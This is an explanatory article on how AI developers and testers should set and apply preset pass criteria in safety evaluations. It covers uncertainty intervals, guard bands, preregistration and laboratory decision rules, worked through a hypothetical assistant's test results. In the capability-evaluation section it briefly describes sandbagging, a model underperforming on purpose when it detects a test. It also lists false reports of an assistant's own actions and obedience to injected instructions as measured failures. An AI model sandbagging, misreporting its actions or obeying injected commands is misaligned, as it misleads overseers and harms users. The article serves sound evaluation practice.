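# Handling near-threshold results against preset pass criteria in safety evaluations

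## Pass criteria, and how a result comes close to one

A safety evaluation is one or more tests that show whether a system is safe enough for some use. AI developers and outside testers run such evaluations before a release. They put many requests to a model and count, for instance, how often it helps with something harmful. Often they also write down a pass criterion in advance, which states what result will count as good enough. A result just above or below the criterion needs more discussion than one far from it, and so does a set of results that meets most of the criteria but misses one. Clinical researchers, testing laboratories, drug manufacturers and space agencies faced these cases long before AI developers did.

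### What a criterion consists of

A pass criterion consists of a measure, a threshold, and a rule for comparing the two. "The system should rarely help criminals" has none of these. "The system answers at most 2% of harmful requests" has a measure (the share of harmful requests answered) and a threshold (2%), but it still lacks a rule. Evaluators must decide whether the 2% applies to the share they count in one test or to the share the system would answer over all requests of that kind. They must also decide whether a count just under the limit passes if a worse system could easily have produced it by luck.

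People who test physical goods have a settled vocabulary for this. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), published by OIML, the intergovernmental body that harmonises rules for measuring instruments, reproduces a guide called JCGM 106. The guide, from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, includes the example of a requirement that a sample of industrial waste water contain no more than 10 nanograms of dissolved mercury per litre. A test of conformity has three steps: measure the property, compare the result with the requirement, and decide what to do. The comparison uses a decision rule, which is a documented statement of how to account for measurement uncertainty when accepting or rejecting the item.

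*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes a scenario that makes a comparison without such a statement. An organisation's risk threshold is 0.25, the system's estimated risk score is 0.18, and the system counts as acceptable because its score is below the threshold. The system may be acceptable, but the scenario gives no error range for the 0.18, so nobody can tell whether the gap is wide or narrow.

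In this hypothetical example, a company wants to release an AI assistant. All the numbers are made up. Before testing, the company sets four criteria, and it will release the assistant only if all four are met. One criterion concerns injected instructions, which are commands that an attacker hides in material the assistant reads, such as a web page or an email. Another concerns the assistant's false reports of its own actions, such as saying it ran a check that it never ran.

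| Measure | Threshold | Found in the test | Rate | Criterion met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | at most 2% | 23 of 1,000 | 2.3% | No |
| Harmless requests refused | at most 5% | 31 of 1,000 | 3.1% | Yes |
| Injected instructions obeyed | at most 1% | 4 of 500 | 0.8% | Yes |
| False reports of its own actions | at most 3% | 5 of 400 | 1.25% | Yes |

The assistant meets three criteria and misses one by 0.3 percentage points, which is three answers in a thousand.

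A result is near-threshold if its uncertainty interval contains the threshold, or if it lies within a margin of the threshold that the evaluators fixed in advance. It is called a near miss if it fails and a narrow pass if it passes. The 2.3% is a near miss, since a 95% interval around it runs from about 1.5% to 3.4%. If that figure is a concern, the 0.8% for injected instructions should be too, because two more obeyed instructions would have raised it to 1.2% and given the company a second miss.

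### The score and the true rate

The 23 harmful answers come from 1,000 requests, but the company wants to know how the assistant will behave on the far larger number that the public will send. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluation results, treats every score as a noisy estimate of an underlying population quantity. On a benchmark of a few thousand questions, a two-point gap between two models is often within the noise. In one public comparison of many models, a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

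NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026) makes a related distinction between benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, and generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has a larger error range because it has to allow for which questions happened to get into the test. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. If it is unclear which of the two a pass criterion refers to, a result close to the threshold can easily lead to a dispute.

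All of this also applies outside AI. As OIML points out, nobody observes the length of a steel block either, only the reading of a micrometer. The closest match to the company's first criterion is in *Conformity assessment of processes and lots in the framework of JCGM 106:2012* (2024), which applies the same scheme to proportions. A batch of goods conforms if the actual share of defective units stays within an upper limit, and the measurement uncertainty is then sampling uncertainty. The company's criterion poses the same problem, with harmful answers in place of defective units.

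The usual way to express sampling uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval. For a proportion p found in n trials, one good method is the Wilson interval, whose formula appears in *CogniLoad* (2025), a paper on a reasoning benchmark:

(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96 for 95%.

Suppose the risk score of 0.18 in the scenario above were a proportion. If it came from 9 failures in 50 cases, the interval would run from about 10% to 31%, and the 25% threshold would lie well inside it. With 900 failures in 5,000 cases, the score would be the same, but the interval would run from about 17% to 19%, well below the threshold.

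The "95%" describes the method used to calculate the interval. If testers repeated the whole test many times with fresh requests and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate, which is fixed. Many people use a simpler formula, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which relies on the central limit theorem. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against this formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred datapoints. Intervals of this kind account only for sampling error. Requests that do not resemble real use, or a grader who mistakes refusals for answers, can make the score wrong by more than the interval's full width.

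Very low harm rates are also hard to test for. If a system does something disastrous once in 10,000 requests, a test with 1,000 requests will show no disaster about 90% of the time, so a clean result provides almost no evidence of safety. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) shows that for any standard of evidence and any limit on the number of trials, there is a harm rate below which a zero-harm result is not informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts. The proof assumes that the trials are approximately independent. A company that sets such a low rate as a criterion cannot check it with a test of ordinary size.

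Because scores are noisy, two kinds of wrong verdict are possible. False rejection means failing a system that meets the requirement; false acceptance means passing one that does not. Suppose the company simply compares the count with the limit. An assistant with a true rate of exactly 2% meets the first criterion, but in a test with 1,000 requests it will fail about 44% of the time. An assistant with a true rate of 2.5% does not meet it, and will pass about 18% of the time. (Both figures follow from the binomial distribution.)

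OIML calls the chance of a false rejection "producer's risk" and the chance of a false acceptance "consumer's risk", after the party each error harms: the manufacturer who loses money by scrapping good parts, or the buyer who is hurt by receiving bad ones. With an AI release, the harm is divided less evenly. The developer bears most of the harm from a false rejection, in delay and extra work, though users also lose a tool that would have served them. Some of the harm from a false acceptance falls on people who never chose to use the system, such as the target of a fraud it helped to plan. A developer who writes its own criteria and runs its own tests is therefore affected much more directly by false rejections than by false acceptances.

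If the company worries more about false acceptance than false rejection, it can keep the limit of 2% for the true rate but require a measured rate of, say, 1.5% or less. The gap between the two numbers is called a guard band. It makes false acceptance less likely but false rejection more likely, and the company needs a larger test to reduce both.

### Requirements to satisfy and levels to stay under

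All four of the company's criteria are requirements the assistant must satisfy. In evaluations for dangerous capabilities, by contrast, the reassuring result is that the model cannot do something. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) works through a case in which a decision maker fears that software developers employed at critical infrastructure might use a model to attack it. Its threshold is the ability to generate code that spreads through a network and causes damage 10% of the time.

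Capability evaluations often need two thresholds. Evaluators treat the capability as absent if the score is below the rule-out threshold, and as present if it is above the higher rule-in threshold. A score between the two isn't enough on its own to settle whether the capability is present. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, asks developers to state which results would rule a capability in or out (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025).

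"Close" means something different in the two settings. When the company's assistant answers 2.3% of harmful requests, the uncertainty comes mostly from sampling, and a bigger test would reduce it. The harm also grows gradually, since an assistant at 2.3% gives three more bad answers per thousand requests than one at 2%. A score on a dangerous-capability test is more like a lower bound on what the model can do. The testers may have prompted the model badly, or it may have refused tasks it could do, or underperformed on purpose because it detected the test (sandbagging). Running ten times as many trials with the same poor prompting would narrow the interval, but the estimate would still be too low. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* argues that even a variety of tests may not help with sandbagging, because if the model follows a single strategy whenever it infers that it is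 being tested, that strategy limits how much information all the tests together can yield.

A score slightly under a danger threshold is a warning, even though the model hasn't crossed the threshold. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, from the Frontier Model Forum, describes how the large AI developers in that industry body approach this. Far from a threshold, a modest rise in scores may need no deeper assessment, since even a significant measurement error would not bring the model near it. Close to a threshold, small gains on a benchmark could be meaningful steps toward the danger, and developers may prefer to test too many models in depth, because missing a harmful capability is worse than doing extra testing. The companies are describing their own emerging practice, so the report is better evidence of what they consider sensible than of what each does under a launch deadline.

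### Why the criteria come first

Suppose the invented company had set no criteria, or had left itself free to revise them. After seeing 2.3%, its staff might say that four of the 23 requests were perhaps not really harmful, or that 2% was a round number anyway. Both points may be correct, and the people who raise them may be honest. But if the count had been 19, nobody would have rechecked it or searched the other 981 transcripts for harmful answers that the graders had missed. When people make corrections only after a bad result, the corrections all move the result toward a pass.

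The best evidence that this happens comes from clinical trials, though it is not conclusive. A trial's primary endpoint is the one outcome its investigators have said in advance they will judge it by. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, reviewed 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by a US government institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had publicly registered its outcomes in advance, and 17 reported a significant benefit on the primary endpoint. All 25 later trials had registered theirs, and 2 reported such a benefit.

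A comparison of two periods cannot prove that registration made the difference, because other things also changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin checked some of the alternative explanations. The later trials used placebos about as often as the earlier ones, so tougher comparisons do not explain the drop. It is more telling that 12 of the 25 registered trials found a significant positive effect on some other cardiovascular measure. If their investigators had been free to choose the endpoint afterwards, those 12 trials might have been published as successes.

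Registration does not stop people from switching, either. Chen, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome*, compared 389 published trials with their registry entries and found that 130 (33%) had changed at least one primary endpoint. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, a literature review, cites a similar median of 31% across 27 earlier studies. Chen and colleagues also found that the trials with a change reported effects 16% larger on average. This finding is less certain than the first, because the difference shrank to 4%, with an interval that included no difference, when they left out trials with more than two groups of patients.

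For AI evaluations, the evidence is thinner and the advice rests mostly on argument. Gekker and colleagues want experts to agree on thresholds while they design the evaluation, arguing that a dispute at that stage does far less damage than one over a finished result. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026), which proposes a system of deployment gates and reports no experiments, argues that adjusting a threshold after seeing outcomes introduces selection bias. It adds that writing a plan in advance makes explicit the trade-off between blocking safe deployments and allowing risky ones.

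A few research teams have used strict versions. In *Located but Not Releasable* (2026), the researchers archived their criteria file with a hash, a digital fingerprint that exposes any later edit, before they took the corresponding measurements. They also wrote down beforehand what they would claim after each possible outcome. All three gates of the first stage failed. By their account, they lowered no threshold, and each failure determined the design of the next stage. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026), the researchers went further and registered their datasets, settings, exclusion rules and thresholds on March 25, 2026, before the models they would test existed, so nobody could have tuned the thresholds to the results, even unconsciously. A company evaluating a particular product can seldom set its thresholds before the product exists, but it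 can archive its criteria file before it takes measurements.

### A cliff and a suggestion

One of two opposite mistakes with a near-threshold result is to treat an assistant at 1.9% as safe and one at 2.1% as dangerous, although nothing changes abruptly at 2%. OIML describes the choice of limits as a business or policy decision that depends on the consequences of falling short. The same is true of danger thresholds, whose values are even less certain. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) derives misuse thresholds from expected harm, a principled method, but still reports important quantitative uncertainties for its cyber threshold and a lack of key expert estimates for biology. Someone who makes this mistake will be alarmed by the company's 2.3% and reassured by its 0.8%, when a slightly different draw of requests could have reversed both verdicts.

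The other error is to treat the threshold as optional once the result is in. The company could just as well have chosen 2.5%, and people usually start from this to argue that 2.3% must be fine. But the company had every opportunity to choose 2.5% before it knew which number would help, and it did not. The argument also has no natural stopping point. If 2.3% is acceptable because it is only 0.3 points above 2%, then 2.6% is acceptable because it is only 0.3 points above 2.3%. The invented assistant missed its first criterion, even though its true rate may well be 2% or lower.

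## Writing criteria that settle near misses in advance

The hypothetical company promised to release its assistant only if it met all four criteria. It did not write down what would happen after a miss, how many requests the test needed, or who would make the final decision, so its staff now have to decide these things already knowing the 2.3% result.

### One threshold or two

Separate rule-out and rule-in thresholds, with an undecided zone between them, make a single answer matter less. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for its models Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 includes a test with such a pair. To learn whether the models' skill in biology required the stricter safeguards of its AI Safety Level 3 Standard, Anthropic gave them long virology tasks that covered both workflow design and laboratory protocols. A score below 50% ruled out the dangerous level of skill, a score above 80% ruled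 it in, and anything between called for additional evaluation.

Sooner or later a model will land one point from an edge of the middle zone, but less depends on those edges. If Anthropic had used a single threshold at 65%, a one-point difference there would have determined whether a model got ordinary or strict safeguards. At the zone's 50% edge, it determines only whether the model gets ordinary safeguards or some more testing. A middle zone works only if it is wide compared with the noise in the test. If a model solved 13 of just 20 tasks, its score would be 65%, in the middle of the zone, but the 95% interval would run from about 43% to 82% and cover the whole zone.

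Anthropic also ran a trial in which people drafted a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some with only the internet and some with a model as well. Uplift was the average score of the group with the model divided by the average score of the group without it. Anthropic judged that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significantly to it. Each group had only 8 to 10 people, so the result was bound to be noisy. One model had an uplift below 2.8, but Anthropic still considered it too close to rule the danger out. That was the cautious reading, but the published criterion doesn't specify how far below 2.8 a result must be to rule the danger out.

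Anthropic did define "close" for another test, which measures whether a model can design DNA fragments that would assemble into a dangerous virus and get past gene-synthesis companies' screening. A model reaches the threshold if it fully manages both for at least one pathogen, against several screening methods. It is close if it gets past at least one screening method and meets most of the requirements for assembly. Two evaluators with the same results should agree on whether a model is close, and they don't have to decide what "close" means while looking at a model they would like to release.

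A middle zone can also represent a moderate level of danger. More testing is then the wrong response, because there may be no doubt that the model belongs in that zone. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory sorted 18 models into green, yellow and red zones, using a yellow line as an early warning and a red line to mark intolerable risk. Green models are suitable for routine deployment with monitoring, yellow models need stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and red models require the developer to suspend development or deployment until it has reduced the risk.

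For biological and chemical risks, the laboratory could not rule out that most of its models were in the yellow zone. The colour scheme has no instruction for this near-threshold result, so a developer who uses such zones still needs a written rule for results too close to a line to call. The simplest rule is to treat the model as being in the more dangerous zone until further tests show otherwise.

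Criteria with an undecided zone also need to say how an undecided result will be resolved. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reads a report on each model's capabilities and, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, that it hasn't, or that it needs a deeper evaluation, such as testing by experts or outside assessors. Deeper evaluation is a sensible option, but it can be used to put off a decision. The criteria should name the deeper evaluation and state which verdict applies if doubt remains afterwards, so that the decision isn't left to depend on the launch date.

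### The safety margin

A safety margin is the gap between the worst result a developer will accept and the level at which the risk becomes unacceptable. Section 1's guard band is a margin against measurement error. Metrologists have formulas for its width, but there are no formulas for margins kept for other reasons.

The European Commission released its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI on July 10, 2025, as a voluntary tool to help developers comply with the AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Developers who sign up to the code's *Safety & Security Chapter* must define measurable tiers of risk and include a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for changes in the source of the risk, such as a model becoming more capable after the assessment. It must also account for weaknesses in the assessment itself,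 such as poor prompting, for how accurate similar assessments have been, and for safeguards that users get around or switch off.

The Code sets no size for the margin. Signatories must instead give the EU's AI Office the details of the margin they used, together with the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold. They must also act if they can foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable, which covers a model just under a tier whose successor version is already in training. (The Code's glossary uses "near miss" for a serious incident that almost happened, a different sense from the one used here.)

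Past accuracy is the easiest of these to turn into a number. Suppose the invented company had reviewed its earlier releases and found that the share of harmful requests answered was a fifth higher in real use than in the test. To stay within 2% in use, an assistant would then need a rate of at most 1.67% on requests like those in the test. Without such a record, the company would have to guess the difference, but it could still write down its guess.

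Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, recommend building the margin into the threshold. They would set the threshold where a model adds "substantially" to a risk, meaning more than detectably, rather than where the risk becomes severe. For models whose parameters anyone can download, they suggest a threshold about halfway to the level of a human expert, because the developer cannot withdraw such a model after release. They also recommend setting some thresholds without counting safeguards, since users can often bypass them.

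Raman and colleagues let developers compare the threshold with either the average result or the upper end of its confidence interval. This choice can decide whether a system passes when its result is near the threshold. If the company's assistant had answered 17 of the 1,000 harmful requests, it would have passed on the average (1.7%) but failed on the upper end of the 95% interval (2.7%). When the interval overlaps the threshold, Raman and colleagues want a larger sample, which a developer can plan and budget for in advance.

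The company should record any margin separately from the limit and state its purpose. If the file contains only "2%", someone will argue after a 2.3% result that 2% was conservative, and they may be right. But a margin meant for changes after release is still needed for those changes, so the company should not use it to excuse the test result.

### How many requests the test needs

Suppose the company had made its first criterion stricter, so that the assistant passes only if the test shows, at one-sided 95% confidence, that its true rate is under 2%. An assistant with a true rate of exactly 2% would then have at most a 5% chance of passing. To pass a test with 1,000 requests, the assistant could give no more than 12 harmful answers.

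An assistant with a true rate of 1.5% is within the limit and should pass. In 1,000 requests it will give 15 harmful answers on average, and it will give 12 or fewer only about 27% of the time. The company would therefore reject it in nearly three tests out of four.

The number of requests needed for an 80% chance of passing is approximately

n = [(1.645·√(p₀(1−p₀)) + 0.842·√(p₁(1−p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

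where p₀ is the limit and p₁ is the true rate. The 1.645 comes from the 5% risk of passing an assistant at the limit, and the 0.842 from the 80% chance of passing a good one. With a limit of 0.02 and a true rate of 0.015, the top line is 0.2303 + 0.1023 = 0.3326. Dividing by 0.005 gives 66.5, and squaring that gives about 4,400 requests. In a test of that size, a measured rate of up to about 1.65% would pass.

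The answer depends heavily on how good the assistant really is:

| True rate | Requests needed for an 80% chance of showing it is under 2% |
|---|---|
| 1.0% | about 1,000 |
| 1.5% | about 4,400 |
| 1.8% | about 29,000 |

So a test with 1,000 requests is large enough for an assistant at about 1%, but a company that expects 1.5% should know before it starts that the result will probably be inconclusive. A safety margin makes the problem worse. If the company lowered its limit to 1.67% for the reason given above, testing an assistant at 1.5% would take about 35,000 requests, and improving the assistant would probably be cheaper.

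The test for the injected-instruction criterion is even smaller, with only 500 attempts. To show that the rate is under 1%, the test must find that the assistant obeyed at most one injected instruction. An assistant with a true rate of 0.5%, half the company's limit, would pass only about 29% of the time.

These figures assume the requests are independent. If the 4,400 requests were ten rewordings each of 440 originals, the test would provide less information than the same number of independent requests, because an assistant that answers one version will often answer the other nine.

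The company must also decide whether the assistant passes only when the test shows a rate under 2%, or passes unless the test shows a rate over 2%. A small test can rarely show either, so it hurts the company under the first rule, which gives the company a reason to pay for a larger test, and helps it under the second. If the criterion doesn't specify which rule applies, whoever pays for the test has a reason to keep it small.

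### A consequence for every outcome

A plan that sets a threshold without stating what follows from each result only postpones the argument over a near miss. *Located but Not Releasable*, whose hashed criteria file Section 1 described, states an unusually complete set of consequences. Its experiments tested whether an intervention could get a small language model to act on knowledge of cause and effect that it had learned but did not use. For the last experiment, the plan defined five outcomes: success, failure, an intermediate result, data too weak to decide, and patterns that fitted none of the other descriptions. An order of priority ensured that only one could apply.

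The experiment failed, and the plan allowed a follow-up experiment only after a success, so the follow-up did not take place. This is a single-author preprint about a very small model, and little money depended on the outcome. It shows that people can write and follow such a plan, but not how a company would behave with a launch at stake.

The company could have written something similar for its first criterion. With 1,000 requests, the 95% interval contains 2% whenever the assistant gives between 12 and 28 harmful answers, so the near-threshold results are known before anyone runs the test:

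| Harmful answers in 1,000 | Verdict | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | Clear pass | Criterion met |
| 12 to 20 | Narrow pass | Criterion met; staff check a sample of real conversations every week for three months |
| 21 to 28 | Near miss | Criterion not met and no release; the company either improves the assistant or runs one larger test of a stated size, whose result stands |
| 29 or more | Clear miss | Criterion not met and no release; the company reworks the assistant and repeats all four tests |
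| Any, if graders disagree on more than 10 answers | No verdict | The company repairs the grading before anyone sees a total |

(A clear pass ends at 11 here and not at 12, because the ordinary two-sided interval is slightly stricter than the one-sided test above.)

The 23 harmful answers fall in the third row. Staff could still disagree about whether to improve the assistant or test it again, but the release would not go ahead for now. A result in that row must not be enough on its own to allow a release. If 21 to 28 harmful answers led to a release with extra monitoring, the real limit would be 2.8%, regardless of the limit written in the criterion.

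The row for a narrow pass is the one most likely to be missing, because few people see the need for a plan after a pass. But an assistant that passes with 20 harmful answers is hardly distinguishable from one that fails with 21, so it is reasonable to require some light checking after release. The company will agree to this more readily before it knows the assistant has passed.

The consequences should be things the company can do. Under the European Commission's Code, a signatory who finds a risk unacceptable must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and then repeat the assessment. Its safety framework must already describe, at a high level, which safeguards each tier would require. A developer who has never built those safeguards can in effect only delay, and will be under great pressure to find that the model hasn't reached the tier.

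### Who decides, and what nobody may waive

The criteria should name, by job title, the person who will apply the table. According to Anthropic, one team tested its 2025 models and wrote a report, a second team independently criticised the report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided which safeguards the models needed. The testers had tried several versions of each model from different stages of training, and the report to the decision makers included every score that any version had achieved, which Anthropic called the conservative approach. Developers should decide beforehand which versions' scores will count, because a developer who decides afterwards can pick the version with the most convenient score.

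OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership can approve or reject them, and a board committee provides oversight, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). Under Google DeepMind's policy, appropriate governance bodies approve the company's response when a model reaches an alert threshold. The policy names some councils as examples but doesn't specify which one decides in a given case, so after a near miss, people can look for the council most likely to agree with them.

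In all three companies, people inside the company make the decision. The invented company cannot avoid this entirely, but it can require someone who isn't responsible for the launch date to sign off. It can also require written reasons and specify what happens if the signer is away.

The company should decide at the same time which criteria nobody may waive. A waiver is a recorded decision by an authorised person to go ahead despite an unmet criterion. It is most defensible when the harm is mild, can be undone, and falls on people who can stop using the product. The limit on refusing harmless requests is an obvious candidate for a waiver. If the assistant refused 5.3% of them, users would be annoyed, but the company could release it and fix the problem later.

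Injected instructions are different because an attacker who finds one that works can reuse it thousands of times. The damage may therefore bear little relation to the measured rate, and the victims may have had no say, so there is a good case for allowing no waiver. The criterion for harmful requests covers both situations, because the 1,000 requests may include both requests for help with a minor scam and questions about biological weapons. The company could give the gravest requests their own criterion, which nobody may waive, and let a named person waive the criterion for the rest.

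The EU Code makes a similar distinction. A signatory that finds tiers unsuitable for a risk may use other criteria to judge whether the risk is acceptable, except for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories may proceed only if they have found every risk acceptable. However, they set the tiers themselves, so a signatory can still find a risk acceptable by revising a tier. The Code therefore requires a dated record of how and why the signatory changed its framework.

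### Cases nobody foresaw

A strong objection to setting criteria in advance is that nobody can foresee every case. Gekker and colleagues, who want experts to settle thresholds at the design stage, admit that defining every threat in advance is often unfeasible, and they expect developers to refine the list as they go. Thresholds can also become outdated. One of Anthropic's biology tests used the average score of human experts, 22.1%, as its threshold. An older model had already beaten it, and both new models did too. Anthropic concluded that the test was no longer informative, which seems reasonable, but a developer would like to reach that kind of conclusion about any test with an unwelcome result.

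Developers can partly address this problem by testing the criteria on an existing system before using them on a new one. If a model that everyone considers safe fails, or a plainly dangerous one passes, the developer can fix the criterion before a release depends on it. The invented company could have run all four tests on its previous assistant.

A developer also has to set the measure, the threshold, the number of requests, the version under test, the rules for excluding a request and the consequences of the result in advance, because changing any of them later can turn a near miss into a pass without anyone lying. It can leave to judgement the questions where judgement is harder to avoid, such as whether an equipment fault spoiled a test, what caused a bad result, or whether something alarming turned up that no criterion covers.

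*Located but Not Releasable* shows that preset criteria can settle a verdict without identifying the cause. The first recorded explanation was that the intervention had disturbed the model's behaviour without helping. A person then looked through the detailed records and found that the intervention had not been triggered in any of the 2,400 cases where it was needed. Because the criteria were fixed, the verdict was failure under either explanation, but the two explanations called for different remedies.

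When part of an evaluation can't be scored numerically, a sensible minimum is to decide in advance what question will be asked and who will answer it. Anthropic did this in a test where biosecurity experts spent three days questioning the models. The test had no numerical threshold, but the experts had to report whether releasing the model without the stricter safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk of harmful use.

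Officials should also have more freedom to stop a release than to excuse a miss. If a named official sees something alarming that the criteria didn't catch, she should be able to stop the release on her own authority, even after four passes. If she thinks a miss doesn't matter, she should have to use a waiver, with her reasons on record, and only for a criterion that allows one. This will sometimes delay a perfectly good assistant, and the company will notice each delay. Releasing an unsafe assistant is a harder mistake to notice, because the launch looks successful until something goes wrong.

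## Deciding when the threshold lies within measurement error

A laboratory that tests a machine part or a food sample often has to tell its customer whether the item meets a specification. Sometimes the measured value is so close to the limit that the true value could lie on either side. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, requires the laboratory to agree a decision rule with the customer beforehand and to name it in the report (Section 11). ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from the global association of accreditation bodies, sets out the common rules. UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024), from the British accreditation service, gives numerical examples of them. AI evaluators can use these rules almost unchanged, but they also have to allow for several errors that sampling formulas omit.

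### The laboratories' rules

Every rule compares the measured value with an acceptance limit (AL), which may differ from the threshold. Laboratories call the threshold the tolerance limit (TL). The guard band from Section 1 is the distance between the two:

w = |TL − AL|

Under simple acceptance, the guard band w is zero, and an item passes if its measured value is within the threshold. If the value falls exactly on the threshold and errors in both directions are equally likely, the item has a 50% chance of not conforming. Laboratories also call this rule "shared risk", because an item that narrowly fails has about the same chance of conforming.

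With a guard band, an item has to beat the threshold by w, so for an upper threshold AL = TL − w. Laboratories usually choose w as a multiple of the expanded uncertainty U. The range from U below the measured value to U above it has about a 95% chance of containing the true value. ILAC lists the greatest chance of false acceptance for several widths, assuming a single threshold and normally distributed errors:

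| Guard band | Greatest chance that a passed item does not conform |
|---|---|
| None (simple acceptance) | 50% |
| 0.83 U | 5% |
| U | 2.5% |
| 1.5 U | 0.16% |
| 3 U | less than one in a million |

A third rule has four outcomes. For an upper threshold TL, an item passes if its value is below TL − w, gets a conditional pass between TL − w and TL, gets a conditional fail between TL and TL + w, and fails above TL + w. With w = U, a conditional pass is a narrow pass and a conditional fail is a near miss.

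One of UKAS's examples is a metal container that must withstand a pressure of at least 490 kilopascals (kPa). The laboratory pumps in water until the container bursts, and it knows the bursting pressure with a standard uncertainty u of 8.6 kPa. U is twice that, 17.2 kPa. Because 490 is a lower threshold, the guard band lies above it, and with w = U the acceptance limit is 507.2 kPa. For a measured value y, the probability that the container conforms is

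p = Φ((y − TL) / u)

where Φ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given value. A container that bursts at 509.7 kPa conforms with a probability of 99% and passes under all three rules. At 495.2 kPa the probability is only 73%. That container passes under simple acceptance, fails with the guard band, and gets a conditional pass under the four-way rule.

UKAS counts simple acceptance as a decision rule only if it also caps the uncertainty. Suppose an instrument's error must lie within ±1 and the laboratory measures it as 0.5. If u is 0.1, the instrument almost certainly conforms. If u is 2, the probability that it conforms is 37%, and if u is 10, it is 8%. A laboratory that considers only the measured value would pass the instrument in all three cases. UKAS rejects the argument that a customer may ask the laboratory to ignore uncertainty and accept the risk, on the grounds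 that nobody can accept a risk of unknown size. One of ILAC's model rules therefore allows simple acceptance only if the threshold is more than three times U.

### The four criteria under each rule

For a proportion measured in n trials, a guard band equal to U has the width

w = 1.96·√(TL(1 − TL)/n)

With the invented company's 2% limit and 1,000 harmful requests, the guard band w is 0.87 percentage points. The acceptance limit is then 1.13%, which allows up to 11 harmful answers. This gives the same verdicts as the Wilson interval from Section 1, because a result meets the acceptance limit exactly when the whole interval lies below the 2% threshold.

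| Measure | 95% interval | Threshold | Simple acceptance | With guard band | Four-way rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 1.5 to 3.4% | 2% | Fail | Fail (23 found, 11 allowed) | Conditional fail |
| Harmless requests refused | 2.2 to 4.4% | 5% | Pass | Pass (31 found, 36 allowed) | Pass |
| Injected instructions obeyed | 0.3 to 2.0% | 1% | Pass | Fail (4 found, 0 allowed) | Conditional pass |
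| False reports of its own actions | 0.5 to 2.9% | 3% | Pass | Pass (5 found, 5 allowed) | Pass |

(Section 2 allowed one obeyed instruction because it accepted a 5% risk of passing an assistant at the limit. A guard band of U accepts only 2.5%.)

The tests demonstrate a pass on only two of the four criteria, refusals and false reports. They barely do so for false reports, since a sixth one would have raised the upper end of the interval to 3.2%.

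The 0.8% for injected instructions meets its threshold, but the evidence for that pass is no stronger than the evidence for the miss on harmful requests. If the company calculates u at the threshold and applies the formula for the container, with the sign reversed for an upper threshold, it gets about a 25% chance that the assistant meets the criterion for harmful requests, which would make a "fail" wrong, and about a 33% chance that it doesn't meet the criterion for injected instructions, which would make a "pass" wrong. These figures are rough because the normal distribution fits a count of four badly and the calculation assumes that the company knew nothing about the rates before the test.

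They also differ from the error rates in Section 1, which were the chances that an assistant with a known true rate would pass or fail. The metrology guide JCGM (2012) uses the term "specific consumer's risk" for the chance that a particular item, already measured and accepted, doesn't conform. A company deciding about one assistant needs this kind of figure, while someone writing a rule for many future assistants needs the error rates in Section 1.

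If the company adopted ILAC's three-to-one condition, it could use simple acceptance only for refusals, where the threshold is 3.7 times U. The ratio is 2.3 for harmful requests and 1.1 for injected instructions. Its tests would need about 1,700 harmful requests and 3,400 injection attempts before it could simply compare those measured rates with their thresholds.

### Whether to prove safety or danger

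A guard band can also lie on the other side of the threshold. Čop (2023), in *Statements of conformity provided by laboratories*, distinguishes guarded acceptance, in which an item passes only if it beats the threshold by w, from guarded rejection, in which it fails only if it misses the threshold by more than w. European food inspectors use guarded rejection for pesticide residues, treating a sample as over the legal limit only if the measured value minus U is still above it. They can then be at least 97.5% confident that the sample exceeds the limit. Traffic police do something similar. UKAS calculates that police using a radar gun with a standard uncertainty of 2% must measure about 107 km/h in a 100 km/h zone to be 99.9% sure that the driver was speeding.

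Under the food inspectors' rule, the invented assistant passes all four criteria, because no interval lies wholly above its threshold. It passes three under simple acceptance and two under guarded acceptance. The test results are the same under all three rules, so the number of passes depends entirely on whether the company must show that the assistant is safe or a critic must show that it is dangerous.

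Guarded rejection makes sense when failure brings a penalty, since a court shouldn't fine a driver who may have kept to the limit. A company that delays a release loses time and money, but nobody has accused it of anything, and a false acceptance can hurt outsiders (Section 1). Raman and colleagues recommend "affirmative safety", which puts the burden of proof on the developer, and erring on the side of safety when data are limited. Drug regulators do much the same when they require a trial to rule out a harm larger than a non-inferiority margin (Section 4).

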